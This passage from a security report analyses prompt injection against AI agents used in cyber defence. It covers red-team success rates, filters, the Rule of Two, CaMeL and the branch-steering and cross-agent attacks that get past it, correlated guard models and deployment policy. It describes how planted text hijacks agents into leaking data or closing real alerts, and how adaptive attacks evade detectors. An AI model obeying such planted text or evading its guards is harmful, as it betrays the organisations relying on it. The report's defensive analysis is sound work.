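These attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Real attackers may lack these advantages. The 90% figures therefore show what an attacker could achieve after practising on a copy of the product, which is possible for anything on general sale. A low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence works until people who know its design have tried to beat it. CAI's repair has not had that kind of testing, because its makers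 tried it only on the attacks they had designed it to stop.

The newest models do much better than those 12 defences. In a competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so a real attacker would usually have a lower chance of success on each attempt. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

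Progress varies between companies. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from any developer other than Anthropic. That is more than eight times the rate for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

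### What filters cost

A filter may add little against a persistent attacker. According to VentureBeat, attackers targeting Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a graphical interface in February 2026 had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them after 200 attempts.

Filters can also stop legitimate work. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, tested a detector that halts the agent whenever it suspects an injection. It stopped every attack, but GPT-4o completed only 7% of its ordinary tasks, down from 69%. Their own filter deletes any words that appear to instruct an AI and lets the agent continue. On a standard set of attacks, it cut the success rate from about 35% to 3% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

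That filter suits an office assistant better than a SOC. A SOC needs the planted text as evidence, and it also has to deal with cover stories, which the filter would miss because they contain no instructions.

### Assuming that a hijack will succeed

The case for limiting an agent's powers follows from a simple product:

expected damage = chance of a hijack × damage a hijacked agent can do

If each attempt to hijack an AI agent succeeds 0.2% of the time and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one hijack is about 86%. Better training that halves the success rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to 63%, which reduces the expected damage by only about a quarter. Halving the damage a hijacked agent can do halves the expected damage, however often the attacker tries. Real attempts are not independent, so both percentages are probably too high, but limiting what a hijacked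 agent can do still matters more when the attacker is more persistent.

The oldest such limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. Many companies would struggle to apply it to AI. In its 2025 assessments, Mandiant often found that companies had no register of their AI applications and no list of the applications' components. AI assistants were also exposing old mistakes in file permissions by making it easy to find documents that staff should never have been able to open. One company's leaders worried about theft of their model and poisoning of its training data, but the company had no model or training data of its own because its application used another company's model.

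OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. It tells security teams to check whom the agent is acting for, a check that Hardy's compiler lacked.

Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach. A sandbox stopped the OpenClaw worm completely, though sandboxes have flaws of their own.

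Credentials that expire quickly help most when a thief is slow to use them. Most of the GitHub keys leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day later, and keys that lasted an hour would have expired by then. Such short-lived keys would have helped less against a fast worm such as CanisterWorm.

Human approval works poorly when people have to give it constantly, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. The AI Now Institute adds that someone who must watch every step loses the benefit of automation, and that staff without security training would not recognise the signs of an attack. Approval probably works best for rare, serious actions that a person can judge without reading everything the agent has read.

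### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these limits into a test that a developer can apply before building anything. An agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes material that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an assistant that reads email, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could make it forward private mail to a stranger. The developer can prevent this by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, keeping it away from real private data, or requiring approval for messages to new recipients. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first,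 then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

Defensive AI can seldom avoid the first property. The table applies the rule to the four main defensive jobs.

| Job | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes things or communicates | A way to satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying files | Usually not | No, but other software acts on the score | Already satisfied |
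| Handling alerts | Yes | Only if it can contain attacks | Require approval for containment |
| Reviewing code in a build pipeline | Often, through stored keys | Usually, by posting comments or running tests | Run the review where there are no keys |
| Penetration testing | The tester's own computer and keys | Yes | Use an isolated machine with nothing else on it |

The file classifier easily satisfies the Rule of Two, yet it can still label malware harmless. Meta says the rule doesn't cover lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer, but in security work a wrong answer can be the most damaging result. The rule also doesn't count output that other systems trust, which was one of the conditions that let the Trivy attack spread.

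### CaMeL on one small task

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed CaMeL, a system that lets an agent read untrusted text while keeping that text away from its decisions. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

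1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address.
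4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email, which a stranger may have written.
5. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks a rule that messages may go only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address isn't on the trusted list, the user has to approve it.

Suppose the email contains planted instructions for an AI to forward the whole inbox. They may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything, and the program contains no such step. The instructions might instead get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues found this gap in the two-model arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. The label and the rule close it because the interpreter tracks where the address came from.

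The design uses ideas from older security engineering. The system fixes the command before it reads the data, as with a parameterised query. The labels serve a purpose similar to Hardy's capabilities, because they indicate what the program may do with each piece of data.

Somebody has to write the rules, however. Willison is uneasy about any system that asks ordinary users to think about security policies.

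### What CaMeL costs in completed work

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Later results in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) are less favourable. Across five models and 112 tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to specialists, putting every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

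On a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models account for nearly all of that improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, CaMeL would have reduced the number of tasks completed without preventing any attacks on this test. But the test used fixed attacks, and CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so its advantage should be larger against an attacker who adapts.

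Most of the lost work came from having to plan before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent learns that it needs another step only after seeing a tool's result, and under CaMeL it can't add one. This is a serious handicap for security investigations, where an analyst reads one log to decide which to open next.

The attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a lead agent collected job applicants' details from a database containing planted text, then put a summary into its message to a third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the details to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately and hiding the data from the receiving agent's planner. After the change, none of the 949 attempts on each model succeeded,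 but completed work fell by another 3.2 points on average.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) builds a similar system with formally verified code and compares it with CaMeL, revealing weaknesses in CaMeL's interpreter. For instance, CaMeL can keep treating a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

### Steering a plan that already exists

CaMeL fixes the possible steps in advance, but untrusted data can still decide which of them the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for every screen the agent might meet, so its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make the agent click through to the attacker's website,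 because the plan already included a step for dealing with cookie notices.

The isolated agent also completed far fewer tasks. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the isolation, it completed 28% with one attempt at each and 57% with five. The five-attempt result is the basis for the usual summary that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Processing costs rose by a factor of 1.88.

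Branch steering matters a great deal for defensive AI. A plan for handling an alert might have a quarantined model judge whether the attack is real, then isolate the computer if it is and close the alert if it isn't. CaMeL prevents planted text from triggering many harmful actions, such as emailing the company's files to a stranger, but the text can still change the model's judgment, so the agent could close the alert on a real attack.

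A company can reduce the harm from a wrong answer by checking an AI agent's plan before the agent uses any tool, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) do in *CaMeLoT*. Their software turns the plan into a map of every path the agent could take, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. In one example, a SOC rule requires the incident response team to approve the isolation of any computer. If a plan contains a path to isolation without that approval, the software sends that path to the planner and requests a corrected plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

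### When a second AI guards the first

Building a system like CaMeL takes work, and companies often find it easier to add another AI that checks the first. If each misses 5% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they have exactly the same weakness, both miss 5% and the guard adds nothing. For cases in between,

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

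where p is the miss rate of each and r is the correlation between their mistakes.

| Correlation | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of attacks that get through.

Models share some weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, though participants could carry ideas from one model to another, which may exaggerate the overlap. But 95 attacks that beat the open model Qwen failed on every closed model. A guard from a different developer is therefore probably better than a second copy of the same model.

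An attacker who adapts can search for text that gets past both detectors, which raises both miss rates above 5%. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors, and conclude that adding more does not solve the underlying problem. Foerster and colleagues used an independent model to check the first model's reading of the screen. A specially altered advertisement still got past the check, even when they set it to favour security over usefulness.

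Changing what the guard reads helps more. The guard designed by Ying and colleagues sees the user's request, a cleaned-up record of earlier steps and the action the agent proposes, but never the outside content. It checks whether the action serves the request. Attack success fell to 0.65%, and the agents completed only 1.45% less work on average. The attacker's words can't reach this guard directly, so it is less likely to fail along with the agent. But the attacks were written by hand and nobody had optimised them against the guard, so the 0.65% figure still needs the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues applied. The guard also can't tell whether the agent has drawn the right conclusion from the outside content, because it never sees that content.

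### Output that people can check without trusting the AI

A company doesn't need to trust an AI whose work it can verify by other means. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Ordinary software checks every step of such a proof, so a compromised model can't get a false proof accepted unless the checker has a flaw. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this work with the proof of one operating system kernel, seL4, which took 20 person-years.

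The check covers only the property someone wrote down. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't rule out crashes on larger inputs or the theft of passwords. A compromised model could pass the check by proving something true but unimportant, so people still have to read the statement it proved. A valid proof also doesn't protect the computer where the model worked, which hostile code could have taken over in the meantime.

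In other defensive work, engineers can check an AI's reports of problems but not its assurances of safety. If an AI reports a flaw and supplies an input that crashes the program, an engineer can run that input in a sandbox to confirm the crash, but there is no comparable test for a report that a library is safe. It is therefore much safer to rely on an AI's reports of problems than on its assurances, and alert handling and code review depend heavily on those assurances.

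### The dispute over deploying defensive AI

After its Friendly Fire demonstration, AI Now advised organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, and urged governments to reconsider deployments there. Its full report specifies that no agent should read untrusted material if it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if its output informs safety-critical decisions. These conditions are much stricter than the Rule of Two, which lets an agent that reads untrusted material have one of the rule's other two properties. They would rule out most of the defensive work described here, including an alert assistant that only gives advice.

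Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak rest on the opposite judgement. Both companies promote their models for finding software flaws and preparing fixes, and Daybreak includes a programme for the maintainers of open-source projects. The argument is that attackers will use AI to find the same flaws, so defenders have to find and fix them first.

AI Now replies in its report that claims about AI's offensive abilities are still unsubstantiated. That is no longer true, given the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models. If defenders gave up AI, they would still face attackers who use it.

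The figures for the risks and benefits of defensive AI measure different things. Friendly Fire shows that a hijack is possible, but not how often one would happen or how many flaws would go unrepaired if defenders stopped using agents. Mandiant describes SOC teams using AI to search a month or more of closed incidents for a shared cause, and calls AI a force multiplier, but doesn't measure the gain. The count of 123 libraries is a firmer result, but like any count of flaws found by AI, it measures work done rather than attacks prevented. A repair protects users only after a maintainer accepts it and they install the new version, and such counts leave out any harm done through the AI tools themselves.

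Whether an AI reviewer is worth its risks depends on how many break-ins it prevents, how often it is hijacked, and how much harm a hijack does compared with an ordinary break-in. As an invented example, suppose attackers send a company 20 malicious packages a year. Its staff catch five on their own and 18 with an AI reviewer, so the reviewer prevents 13 break-ins. Suppose also that five of the packages carry text aimed at the reviewer, and that this text hijacks it 20% of the time, which gives an average of one hijack a year. The reviewer is worth having unless one hijack does more harm than 13 ordinary break-ins. A hijack might do that much harm if the reviewer runs on a machine that holds the keys for publishing the company's software, but it almost certainly won't if the reviewer runs on an isolated machine without keys.

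AI Now is therefore right about many agents as companies run them, with broad permissions and access to keys, but its evidence doesn't support giving up defensive AI that works under tight limits. The case for Glasswing and Daybreak is strongest where people can test what the AI reports, and weakest where an agent approves software or closes an alert without review.

### Current official guidance

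Governments are giving mixed signals about adopting AI. The five-country guidance of May 2026 and the Australian notice of July both favour starting with low-risk tasks. But AI Now lists the White House's 2 June executive order on AI innovation and security among the initiatives that speed up the adoption of defensive AI.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises assuming that a hijacked agent will do whatever its tools allow, and this is the easiest advice to apply to a particular system. By that standard, using an agent to search closed incidents for patterns is a reasonable place to start, provided it can't send data out and people check its suggestions. Starting with an agent that can disconnect computers without approval would be unreasonable, even if its model has an excellent score for resisting prompt injection.
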